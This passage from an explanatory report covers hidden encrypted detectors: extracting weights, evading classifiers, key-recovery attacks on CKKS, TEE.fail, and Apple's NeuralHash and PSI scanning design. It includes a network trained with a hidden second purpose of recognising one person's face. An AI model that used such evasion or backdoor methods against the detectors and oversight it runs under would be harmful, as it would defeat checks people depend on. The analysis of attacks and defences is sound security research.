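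If the server colludes with the client, it can send back the encrypted weights in place of the answer. The company can't read the ciphertext without the client's key, so it does its part of the decryption as usual, and the client gets the weights. The server and client can repeat this until they have the whole network. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack.

The defence mixes a second calculation into the same ciphertext, and only the company knows its answer. The company checks that answer before it helps decrypt the rest. For a network with 32,000 weights, the chance of missing a theft was about 1.5 in 10²⁸, and the check used only 0.2% of the ciphertext's capacity.

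A holder who runs an encrypted detector could try a similar trick even if it sees only how the owner responds. In the Paillier version, suppose an encrypted weight is 3. The holder can subtract 2.5 under encryption and submit the result as a score. The owner decrypts 0.5, treats it as a detection and closes the account. If the holder subtracts 3.5 instead, the account stays open. By halving the range of possible values with each test, the holder can find the weights one at a time without unusual inputs. To prevent this, the owner needs proof that each score came from a real run of the detector. With some encryption schemes, decrypted results can reveal the secret key.

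### Getting past a detector without knowing its target

Someone who wants to get one item past a detector doesn't need to learn most of its weights. In the three-feature example, the input (2, 0, 2) scores 6 and sets off the detector. The holder mixes it with the harmless input (0, 0, 0). At half strength, (1, 0, 1), the mixture still sets off the detector, but at a quarter and then three-eighths it doesn't. After these three tests, the holder has a version that passes, without working out any weights.

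The holder can use the same method on a picture by blending it with a harmless one. If the blend looks too different from the original, the holder can move along the boundary to find a version closer to the original. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues also move along the boundary, but to recover the network. The holder's search takes far less work because it covers only the area around one picture.

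People who can't see the detector's answers can still try to evade it by encrypting a file, agreeing on code words or using another device. Hiding the criterion makes this harder, because they don't know what to change and never find out whether they changed enough.

### Making consequences less informative

An owner who has to act on detections can make those actions harder for the holder to learn from, but each way of doing this makes the detector less useful.

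The owner could wait to act until an account has, say, 30 flagged messages. A holder who already has one message that the detector flags can send 29 slightly different versions of it and then a test message. If the owner doesn't act, the test message wasn't flagged, so the account is still at 29 and the holder can go on testing. Each flagged test message now uses up 30 messages and an account, so the search for 1,000 weights takes about 310,000 messages instead of 20,000. But the owner has to ignore everyone with fewer than 30 flagged messages, including someone who sends a single very serious one.

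Delay slows any search in which each test depends on the last. If the owner waits two weeks before closing accounts, 20 rounds of halving take 40 weeks. The holder can save time by using more accounts. Testing 1,000 different amounts of a feature at once, each from its own account, narrows the range about as much as ten rounds of halving. Closing all flagged accounts together once a month slows the search in a similar way, but it doesn't hide which accounts the detector flagged. Delay does little harm to a long investigation, but it doesn't work for a detector that has to stop a payment or block a virus.

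The owner could also act on only one detection in ten, chosen at random. An account that stayed open would no longer prove that the detector didn't fire, and the holder would need to repeat a test 44 times to be 99% sure. But the owner would ignore nine out of ten correct detections.

Having the detector give random wrong answers would do little to stop the holder and would harm innocent people. If one answer in ten is wrong, the holder can run each test nine times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than once in a thousand times. The owner can give the same wrong answer whenever an input recurs, but the holder can then change the input slightly each time. At that error rate, 100,000 out of a million innocent people would lose their accounts.

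Where users see scores, the owner can round them or show only labels. Researchers at Aalto University reported in 2019 that less detailed answers made a network harder to copy, but attacks that use only labels can still extract one exactly. Training a network to resist extraction has had little success so far. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats a method that its designers had presented as the first such defence.

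Limits on the number of queries work better against extraction. The attacker needs a query for each label, and CleverHans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020) points out that the owner can charge for queries or treat them as a warning sign. The Aalto researchers found that spotting suspicious queries works less well if the attacker uses natural examples similar to the training data.

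At 100 messages a day from one account, the 5.3 billion queries in the smaller of Ito and colleagues' attacks would take about 145,000 years. The 20,000 queries for a linear detector would take 200 days, or one day with 200 accounts. Getting a single picture past the detector might take only 20 tests, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also stop ordinary people from using the service.

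## How can the encryption, the implementation or the hardware fail?

A holder who learns only from a detector's answers has to work out its weights one at a time, but with the owner's secret key, the holder could decrypt them all at once. Several attacks recover this key without solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption. Others target the machine that runs the computation, or the mathematical problem itself.

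### Ciphertexts made to reveal the key

Semantic security protects against someone who sees ciphertexts but never learns what they decrypt to. Stronger security is hard to achieve with homomorphic encryption, because anyone who can compute on ciphertexts can also make new ones and pass them off as results.

In the toy LWE scheme from the section on private information retrieval, the key is (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 64. Suppose the holder makes up a ciphertext with the pair (48, 0) and the third number 0. To decrypt it, the owner computes 48 × 3 = 144, which is 16 modulo 64, and subtracts 16 from the third number to get −16, which is 48 modulo 64. Dividing by 16 gives 3, the first number in the key.

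*Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) describes a similar attack on a real scheme, and notes that the key's owner can easily recognise such a crude ciphertext. But the holder could instead send the evaluation key it uses to multiply encrypted numbers, which looks more ordinary. In some schemes, this key is an encryption of the square of the secret key. If the owner decrypted it and disclosed the result, that would reveal information about the secret key.

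The owner of a hidden detector normally keeps decrypted numbers private, but a visible yes or no can be enough for the holder to test guesses about the key. For example, the toy ciphertext with the pair (10, 7) and the third number 34 decrypts to 2. The holder guesses that the key's first number is 3, so it adds 16 to the 10 and 16 × 3 = 48 to the 34. If the guess is right, the two changes cancel and the ciphertext still decrypts to 2. If the holder guesses 2 instead and adds 16 × 2 = 32 to the 34, the ciphertext decrypts to 1. The holder can therefore check a guess using anything that reveals whether the message changed.

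Cryptographers call this a reaction attack. It is harder against schemes based on Ring-LWE, because each change to a ciphertext involves the whole key, and the holder can't guess thousands of numbers together. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) overcome this difficulty for CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted neural networks use, in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*. The holder already has public keys for shifting numbers within a ciphertext, and can use them to build a ciphertext whose result stays within the normal range only if a guess about one chosen number in the key is correct.

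In the attack scenario, a client rejects results outside the expected range, and the server that computed them sees whether the client accepts. Each number in the key is −1, 0 or 1. One test shows whether it is 0, and if it isn't, a second test shows its sign. Recovering a key of 4,096 numbers took about 6,800 tests and 30 seconds. A key of 65,536 numbers took about 109,000 tests and, with the faster of two settings, less than two and a half hours. The attack worked every time. Keys made mostly of zeros, which some systems use for speed, took only 338 to 1,801 tests.

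Earlier attacks of this kind sent many variations of one ciphertext, which a client could notice in its records. Bian and colleagues mix a fresh encryption of 0 into each test, so no two tests look related.

With a hidden detector, the holder acts as the server and the owner as the client. An owner who closes an account whenever a score exceeds a threshold gives a similar signal. If the holder could adapt the attack to that signal, 6,800 tests would be fewer than the roughly 20,000 needed to recover a linear detector with 1,000 features from its answers. The same tests would also expose a network of any depth, whereas extracting even a small network from yes-or-no answers takes billions of queries. The attack fails if the owner decrypts only results that come with proof that they were calculated honestly, but producing such proofs takes a lot of extra computing.

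### When an honest result gives away the key

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) shows that CKKS can reveal its key through its results even when everyone computes them correctly, so the holder can sometimes learn the key without cheating.

Most LWE schemes leave a gap between messages and round off the error during decryption. CKKS skips the rounding and treats the error as a small inaccuracy in the answer, which makes long calculations much faster. In a toy CKKS scheme with the same key and modulus, we encrypt the message 20 with the pair (10, 7) and an error of 1:

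10 × 3 + 7 × 5 + 20 + 1 = 86,

which leaves 22 modulo 64. The owner subtracts 65 and gets 21, which is close enough to 20 for many purposes.

Suppose the owner shares this 21 with someone who has the ciphertext. That person can subtract 21 from 22 to learn that 10 times the key's first number plus 7 times its second is exactly 1 modulo 64. If the owner also shares the decrypted value 29 for a second ciphertext, with the pair (3, 2) and the third number 48, the same subtraction shows that 3 times the key's first number plus 2 times its second is 19 modulo 64. The only solution to both equations is (3, 5), which is the secret key.

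Rounding prevents this. In the earlier scheme, the owner would disclose the message, 2, but not the 33 it came from. The other person could then subtract only 16 × 2 = 32 from the ciphertext's 34, which gives 2 instead of the exact value, 1, so the error would still protect the key.

Li and Micciancio recovered keys in seconds from results computed with several major open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. The calculations were ordinary ones, such as averages and approximations of the logistic function. The libraries had no bug, and CKKS satisfied the usual definition of security. That definition leaves out decrypted results because, with exact encryption, someone who knows the input and the calculation can work out the result anyway. With approximate encryption, the result also contains the error, which they can't work out. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger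 definition that includes decrypted results.

An owner who returns exact CKKS scores to the holder is exposed to this attack, because the holder computed the matching ciphertexts. Keeping the scores private prevents the attack.

According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, the developers of the PALISADE library added a defence before Li and Micciancio published their attack. The owner adds random noise to each result before sharing it, so the equations are no longer exact. The right amount of noise is hard to choose, and *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) cites 2024 attacks that get around the defence when the owner sets the noise for one calculation and somebody performs a different one.

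Averaging the replies to repeated queries can also remove most of the noise. If the owner adds fresh noise with a typical size of 1,000 each time the same ciphertext arrives, the average of a million replies is off by only about 1. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for joint network training, acknowledges this risk in its implementation. The implementation adds eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, the amount its software library uses in tests. This is too little, and repeated queries could exploit it to recover the key. An owner who must share scores should limit how many it shares under one key, or use an exact scheme.

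### Results the holder has made up

A holder that only wants to avoid detection can do so without the private key. The public key lets it encrypt any number, so it can report a low score for every message without running the detector, and the owner can't tell these scores from real ones.

Ordinary PIR has the same weakness. *Authenticated private information retrieval* (Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single server can replace every record with one of its choice before answering, so the client receives that record whatever it asked for. Someone looking up a friend's encryption key could get an attacker's key instead.

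If each record carries a digital signature that the client checks, a malicious server can use the check to find out which record the client requested. Suppose the server has the records (7, 2, 9, 4) and corrupts only the signature on the third. If the client complains or tries again, the server learns that the client requested the third record. Colombo and colleagues call this a selective-failure attack.

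Authenticated PIR gives the client either the correct record or an error, and a server that sees the error still can't tell which record the client wanted. With one server, the client first needs a digest, a short fingerprint that fixes the contents of the whole database. The client must get the digest from somewhere other than the server, such as the database's publisher. The single-server schemes take 30 to 100 times as much computing as the fastest ordinary PIR.

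When at least one of two servers is honest, the check adds almost no time. A lookup among 3.5 million encryption keys took 1.11 seconds with the check and 1.10 seconds without it. For questions such as how many keys belong to a certain domain, the client can have the servers compute the count twice, once multiplied by a secret number. If the count is 9 and the secret number is 7, the answers are 9 and 63. A dishonest server that changed the 9 to 10 would also have to change the 63 to 70 to avoid detection, which it can't do reliably without knowing the 7.

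Authentication is less useful for a detector on somebody's own machine, because the digest would have to come from the holder, who could remove the incriminating files before computing it. Authentication could stop the holder from changing the data between searches, but it can't show that the data were originally complete.

### What an encrypted result reveals about the calculation

In two-party inference, the error in a decrypted result can leak information about the owner's weights to the user, so the BumbleBee system hides the error.

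Suppose the owner has the neuron from earlier sections, with the weights 2, −1 and 3. A dishonest user encrypts three inputs with errors of 1, 10 and 100 instead of small random ones. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives a total error of

2 × 1 − 1 × 10 + 3 × 100 = 292.

If every weight is a whole number between −4 and 5, only the weights 2, −1 and 3 could have produced 292. The owner hides the score with a random number when splitting it into shares, but this doesn't protect the weights, because it changes only the message, not the error.

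A homomorphic scheme has circuit privacy if even someone with the secret key can learn nothing about the calculation from an encrypted result except its output. The usual way to achieve this is to add noise much larger than the error left by the calculation, as in BumbleBee. If the owner adds a random whole number between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000, the user's advantage in telling an error of 292 from an error of 0 is about 0.015%. Making that advantage negligible takes far more noise, which requires a larger modulus and slows the whole calculation.

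When the weights are encrypted, the holder's data need this protection instead. Paillier ciphertexts have no error, but each contains a random factor, which the owner can recover after decrypting the ciphertext. When the phone raises a word's encrypted weight to the power of the word's count, it also raises the factor to that power. An owner could therefore choose the primes 2, 3 and 5 as the factors for three words' weights. If the result's factor is 50, which is 2 × 5 × 5, the message contained the first word once and the third twice.

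In practice, the owner would disguise the primes by raising them to a secret power, since a holder could otherwise recognise them. The product of any 100 of the first 44,000 primes fits in a 2,048-bit key. With a classifier the size of Bowditch and colleagues' classifier for pro-ISIS messages, the owner could read every dictionary word in a typical message, even if all the weights were as promised. The phone can prevent this with little computation by multiplying the final ciphertext by a fresh encryption of 0, which replaces the factor with a random one.

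### Side channels

A side channel is information that leaks from the physical act of computing, such as how long a step takes or how much power it uses. Encrypted-weight inference protects well against side channels on the holder's machine, because that machine never has the secret key or a readable weight. The holder can measure its own processor, but it learns nothing that it couldn't compute from the ciphertexts.

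The owner's machine holds secrets that can leak through its power use. In 2022, researchers at North Carolina State University and elsewhere described RevEAL, an attack on an older version of Microsoft's SEAL library. They measured a processor's power use while it generated the small random errors for an encryption. A single measurement revealed enough about the errors to recover the message. A distant phone user couldn't carry out this attack, because the attacker has to be close to the owner's equipment when it encrypts the weights.

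Timing can leak information to a remote attacker. Bian and colleagues describe an early reaction attack, by Zhang, Plantard and Susilo, in which the attacker learned about the key from how long the client took to respond. An owner can avoid this by responding on a fixed schedule or not responding at all.

### Scrambled weights without a proof

Since encrypted networks are slow, some companies offer faster methods that rearrange a network's numbers instead of encrypting them. *Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes equivariant encryption, a method of this kind from the company Nesa. It transforms a network once, in advance, so that the network works on transformed data and gives transformed answers. The transformed network does about as many multiplications and additions as the original, so it runs at nearly the same speed.

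Buban and colleagues' method is meant to hide a user's text from the machines that run a language model. In the example they analyse, a secret mapping replaces each token with another from a vocabulary of up to 128,000. They compare the method with homomorphic encryption and attribute its security to a "large combinatorial space", meaning that there are too many possible mappings to try.

A large number of possible keys isn't enough for security. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but people solve such ciphers by hand because the most common symbol in a long English text probably stands for "e". An observer can count tokens in a similar way if their mapping stays the same for long enough. Buban and colleagues discuss attackers who search for a mapping that fits the inputs and outputs they have seen, but analyzing particular attacks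 doesn't rule out others. Homomorphic encryption comes with a proof that any successful attack on its ciphertexts would also solve a problem such as Ring-LWE.

Researchers have broken several related methods. *Hidden No More* (2025), by Thomas and colleagues, recovered users' prompts almost perfectly from the internal values of language models, including values that a protection scheme had shuffled. *Game of Arrows* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, describes an attack on weights that an owner has shuffled and multiplied by secret numbers. Multiplying (2, −1, 3) by 10 gives (20, −10, 30), which is longer but points in the same direction. If the owner built the network from a public one, most of its lists of weights still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones, so an attacker can match each scrambled list to its public counterpart and undo the scrambling.

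Scrambling is a poor way to hide a detector. The holder has readable data and must be able to convert it into the form the network accepts, so it can run the network on any input. Because every step is ordinary arithmetic, the holder can also follow gradients through the scrambled weights much as it would through plain ones.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's own operator. The processor encrypts everything the protected program writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program it is running. The detector's owner could check the attestation, send the weights to the protected program, and have it examine the holder's data locally.

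Running a detector in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is far faster than any cryptographic method in this field, because the network computes on unencrypted numbers inside the chip. The detector could also act while offline. But whoever holds the chip also physically holds the secret, which is protected by the chip's design.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current server processors from Intel and AMD. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali's standard rules out this kind of encryption. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret signing keys, including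 keys used to authenticate attestations.

A holder with an attestation key can forge a statement that an ordinary program is a protected one. The owner checks the statement, finds nothing wrong and sends the weights, which the holder can then read. The researchers showed that forged statements also undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's graphics processors, which rely on the main processor's attestation.

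Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, used similar devices on an older type of memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50. Intel and AMD say their protections don't cover such physical attacks. That exclusion may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, but someone who holds a detector may have the machine on a desk at home. Many phones are harder to tap because their memory is mounted directly on top of the processor.

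Breaking one TEE can also expose every copy of a detector. If an owner sends the same weights to a million devices, one successful attacker can publish them. If the devices compute on encrypted weights instead, none of them has the key.

### The problems that have to stay hard

In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently, so a sufficiently large quantum computer would break Paillier encryption. As *TAPAS* (2025) explains, cryptographers have turned to LWE partly because nobody knows an efficient algorithm, quantum or classical, for solving it.

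Most practical schemes use structured variants of LWE. In plain LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients, while in Ring-LWE a fixed pattern turns a single random list into the coefficients of many equations. In the smallest case, the pair (10, 7) gives two equations, one with coefficients 10 and −7 and the other with 7 and 10. This pattern makes the variants faster but also gives attackers something to exploit, although for years the best practical attacks did not use it.

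On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that does exploit the pattern. For a fixed number of random lists, each of length n, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, ignoring some smaller factors. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. At n = 1,024, for example, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

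Those formulas leave out constants, which are enormous here. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated how many quantum operations the algorithm would need to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards based on Module-LWE. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Earlier attacks on these standards take vastly less computing and are still infeasible, so the algorithm does not threaten any standard in use.

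Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). He said it would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more worried, given how fast AI is making discoveries in mathematics. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. In 2024, another quantum algorithm seemed to threaten lattice cryptography in general, but experts found an error in it after eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

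Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the new algorithm affects BFV and CKKS, the efficient schemes for computing on encrypted data, but not GSW, a much slower scheme based on plain LWE, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. CIRG didn't name these schemes, but its statement supports the distinction. The algorithm covers "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, the basis of plain LWE, and its other papers strengthened the case for these lattices.

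"Affected" means that the underlying problem looks less secure than it did. Nobody can decrypt CKKS with the new algorithm, but the reassurance about the standards doesn't automatically apply to CKKS. The algorithm's advantage grows with n, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the standards use lists of only 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding more lists of 256. CKKS uses much longer lists, from 4,096 to 65,536 numbers in the settings that Bian and colleagues attacked. CIRG's estimate doesn't cover lists of that length, and Ryan notes that the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

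The methods for hiding a detector therefore face different risks:

| Based on | Examples | Known quantum attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | Ostrovsky and Skeith's keyword search, Bowditch and colleagues' classifier, ZipPIR | Shor's algorithm breaks it |
| Ring-LWE | networks under CKKS or BFV | a faster algorithm for very large sizes, far from practical |
| Plain LWE | SimplePIR, compute-and-compare obfuscation, GSW | no efficient attack |
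| No hard problem | PIR with two servers that don't share queries | none possible |

CIRG recommends combining schemes that depend on different problems, so that an attacker has to break both. This is easy for a detector with a single layer. The owner splits each weight into two random-looking shares, for example 3 into 10 and 9 modulo 16, and encrypts the first shares with one scheme and the second shares with another. The holder runs both encrypted detectors, and the owner adds the two decrypted scores. This takes little more work than running the detector twice. Adding the results of two separate runs isn't enough for a deep network, because each activation function needs the complete score.

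### Code that the holder can keep

The owner of a hidden detector gives the ciphertexts to the holder, so the holder does not have to intercept them as an eavesdropper would intercept a message. The holder can keep the encrypted weights for decades and decrypt them when a better algorithm or a large quantum computer becomes available. It can also keep its encrypted results and decrypt them then to learn which of its files the detector flagged.

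Switching to better encryption doesn't protect copies that are already distributed. A US government memo described in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2035. Those changes wouldn't make a Paillier-encrypted detector that its owner distributed in 2026 any harder to decrypt.

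How long the ciphertexts will stay secure is uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic have made further discoveries they haven't published. These discoveries prompted US agencies on December 2, 2026 to urge a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption.

An owner therefore has to ask how long the criterion must stay secret, which can be much longer than the detector is in use. A hidden software patch must stay secret for the months it takes most people to install it. Exposing a list of suspects could harm the people on it for the rest of their lives, including any who turned out to be innocent.

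Two-party inference exposes less information to future attacks. The user never receives the weights, and the random shares contain no information about them that a future computer could extract. However, the owner receives the user's encrypted data and could keep it to decrypt later.

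## What happened when hidden detectors were proposed for people's phones, and who could check them?

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check their users' photos against a hidden list of child abuse images. The detector would have looked for copies of images that child-protection organisations had already identified, and only in photos that a user was about to upload to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Apple never put the detector into use, but it published the design in detail, which makes this the best-documented hidden detector meant for ordinary people's phones.

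### Turning a photo into a hash

An ordinary cryptographic hash doesn't work for this, because resizing a picture changes the hash completely. Apple used a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when somebody resizes, crops or recompresses the picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues describe how Apple's version, NeuralHash, works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). A neural network with 1.8 million weights turns the picture into 128 numbers that describe its features. NeuralHash then computes 96 weighted sums of these numbers and records a 1 for each positive sum and a 0 for each negative one, giving a 96-bit hash.

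Suppose a picture has only two features, 2 and −1. The weights 1 and 1 give a sum of 1, so the first bit is 1. The weights 1 and 3 give −1, so the second bit is 0. A slightly edited copy might have the features 2.1 and −0.9. The sums change to 1.2 and −0.6, but the bits stay the same.

### Matching against a list the phone can't read

The phone had to compare these hashes with the list without being able to read the list. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the full protocol. It is a form of private set intersection (PSI), in which two parties find out which items they have in common without revealing the rest.

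The real system uses points on an elliptic curve, but remainders after division by 23 show the idea. Apple turns each hash on the list into a number and raises it to a secret power, say 3. If a listed image's hash becomes 13, the phone receives 12, the remainder of 13³. It also receives 8, which is 2³. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows how to work out the secret power from these values on an ordinary computer.

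Suppose the user has a copy of the listed image, so its hash also becomes 13. The phone picks two random powers, say 2 and 5, and computes 13² × 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3. It then applies the same powers to Apple's numbers, 12 and 8, and 12² × 8⁵ leaves 4. The phone sends Apple the 3 and a packet encrypted with a key made from the 4. Apple raises the 3 to its secret power and gets 27, which also leaves 4, so it can open the packet.

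A photo of a beach might have a hash that becomes 6. With the same random powers, 6² × 2⁵ leaves 2, and the phone again makes the key from 4. Apple computes 2³ = 8, which is the wrong key, so the packet stays closed. Because of the random powers, Apple learns nothing about the beach photo from the 2. The phone performs the same steps for both photos and can't determine which one matched, because it would need the secret power to check whether 12 is 13³ or 6³.

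Comparing each photo with the whole list would take too long, so the photo's hash determines two places in the list where a match could be. The phone prepares a packet key for each place and sends both attempts in random order. Apple fills the empty places with random numbers. Bhowmick and colleagues prove that even a phone that breaks the protocol can obtain only the size of the list, if a standard problem on elliptic curves is hard. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, and anyone who found the secret power could then test any picture against the list.

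### Thirty matches before anyone looks

A single match would not have let Apple see the photo. Each packet, which Apple called a safety voucher, contained one share of a second key belonging to the user's account and a small version of the photo encrypted with that key.

If two matches were enough to recover the key, the phone could hide it as the value of a straight line at x = 0. For the key 7, it might choose the line y = 7 + 2x and put one point from the line in each voucher, such as (1, 9) and (3, 13). One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can have any value at x = 0. Anyone with two points can work out the line and find the 7. Apple's version used a curve that takes more points to determine. According to a forum post in *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children*, Apple's Craig Federighi gave the threshold as 30 images.

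Apple could still have counted a user's matches below the threshold, so the phone would have added occasional fake ones. These would have looked real until the account passed the threshold, when a calculation on extra values in the vouchers would have separated them from the real matches.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple planned to check the opened pictures with a second, independent perceptual hash before a person looked at them, according to an Apple passage quoted by Educated Guesswork. If the pictures were illegal, Apple would report the user and disable the account. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that the phone must learn nothing about the server's results. A disabled account would have revealed a result, but only after about 30 pictures had matched.

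### The network was in plain sight

Apple hid the list but not the network that computed the hashes. The phone had to run the network on every photo, and Apple had already included a copy in its released operating systems. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted the copy and published two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted copy was not the final version.

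*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) cites a 2021 report that ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, contained different pictures that had the same hash without any tampering.

Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and tested how easily they could force collisions. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list. For each of 10,000 other pictures, they picked the most similar hash on the list and used the network's gradients to change the picture until it had that hash. This worked for 90.81% of the pictures, after about 1,200 steps on average. Many of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, though these were often hard to notice.

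An attacker could send such pictures to innocent people to make their phones report matches, or send out huge numbers to overwhelm Apple's reviewers. The attacker would first need a hash from the real list. The blinded list doesn't reveal any, but someone who had known abuse images could compute their hashes. To frame someone, the attacker would also have to get about 30 pictures into the victim's iCloud uploads and fool both the second hash on Apple's servers and a human reviewer. The experiment tested none of these later steps, so it shows that the first check was weak, but not that the whole system would have accused innocent people.

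Evasion is easier than forcing a collision, because any different hash will do. Users don't have to know whether a picture is on the list, because they can alter every picture they are worried about until its hash changes, and check the result on their own machine. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye reported in 2022 that they could do this to more than 99.9% of images with several older perceptual hashes, while keeping the content recognisable. Their attack didn't require knowing how the hash worked internally. A detector can catch more altered copies by accepting hashes that are further apart, but Jain and colleagues estimated that a tolerance large enough to make their attack hard would probably flag more than a billion images a day on large messaging services.

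Apple's cryptography would therefore have kept the list secret, but a careful offender could still have avoided detection. The system could have caught people who didn't try to avoid it.

Apple postponed the launch in early September 2021 and later scrapped the plan, according to notes added to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) It announced the cancellation in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group that wanted the plan back, Apple said that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, which had been the critics' main objection.

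### A network that also recognises one face

The hash network itself can hide a target, even if everyone can read its weights. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who supplies the network for phones, for instance under a government mandate. The attacker wants the phones to find new photos of one particular person as well as copies of illegal images.

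Jain and colleagues started with the design of a network that had won a competition for detecting copied images. Ordinary training gives a picture and its edited copies similar hashes. They added a second goal of giving all photos of the target person similar hashes too, while keeping other people's photos apart. They trained ten such networks, each with 100 photos of a different target, and compared them with ten ordinary ones. The table gives the median results.

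| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score for detecting copies, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photos of the target recognised | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless images wrongly flagged, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden purpose did not visibly worsen the networks' performance on their official task. The hidden recognition worked less well with fewer training photos, recognising 54% of new photos after training on 50 photos and 35% after training on 25. A single network trained to find all ten people recognised 51%.

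The list also needs an entry that the target's photos will match. Adding 100 photos of the person would give the scheme away to anyone who inspected the list. Jain and colleagues found that one entry is usually enough, because the network gives all the target's photos such similar hashes. They averaged these hashes and slightly altered an unrelated picture until its hash matched the average. The experiment used a picture of a dog in place of an illegal image. In a real attack, an auditor would see an illegal image that seemed to belong on the list.

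Jain and colleagues argue that an auditor with the network and the list of hashes would have no reason to suspect a second purpose, because the network doesn't react to faces in general and its internal values look normal. They don't claim that the second purpose is undetectable, so their claim is much weaker than the proofs about undetectable backdoors. An auditor with photos of the target could run them through the system and see that it flags them far more often than photos of other people. A search through photos of likely targets might therefore succeed.

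The attack also assumes that the attacker receives the flagged pictures. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would not have been much of an obstacle on the target's own phone, since at a 67% success rate about 45 photos of the person would reach it. Apple's second hash and human review should have revealed that these were not copies of abuse images. A system that sent its matches straight to a government authority would lack that protection if the authority were the attacker.

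### The argument over a secret list

In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare argues that users expect Apple not to see their private photos, and that in return the list of images the detector looks for should stay hidden from users. A user who could read the list could find out which pictures the detector would catch and remove or alter only those. With private set intersection (PSI), photos that don't match also stay hidden from Apple. In a second assessment, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas stressed that even the information about matching photos stays encrypted while the number of matches is below the threshold.

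Child-protection organisations make a similar argument about innocent users. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that identifies abuse images, wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective and protects privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A system that matches only known images should not report a family's own holiday photos if the hash and the list work as promised.

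Critics doubt that users could rely on this promise. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson and 13 other security researchers argued that even if such a system starts with clearly illegal content, there will be great pressure to extend it, and users will have little power to resist. Under Apple's theorem, a phone can't distinguish a list of abuse images from an equally long list of protest photographs. Hiding the list from offenders therefore also prevents everyone else from noticing if its contents change.

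In 2021, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University published a system that compares images in encrypted messages with a list hidden from the user. They wanted to know whether a service could find known abuse images without reading everyone's messages. After Apple's announcement, they wrote in the *Washington Post* that the technology was dangerous, because a service could swap in a different list without its users ever knowing. They opposed deploying a hidden list, although their research supports the technical case for one.

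Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server could cheat by putting extra hashes in the list's empty places, which are supposed to hold random numbers. The phone couldn't detect the difference. Bhowmick and colleagues note that a third party who knows the true list could certify that the server had built the blinded version correctly, but Apple chose to rely on measures outside the protocol.

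Apple promised to include only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied. Every phone would receive the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it for users to compare. These measures would have made it hard to target one user with a special list. Users would still have had to trust Apple, the organisations and any auditors about what the list contained.

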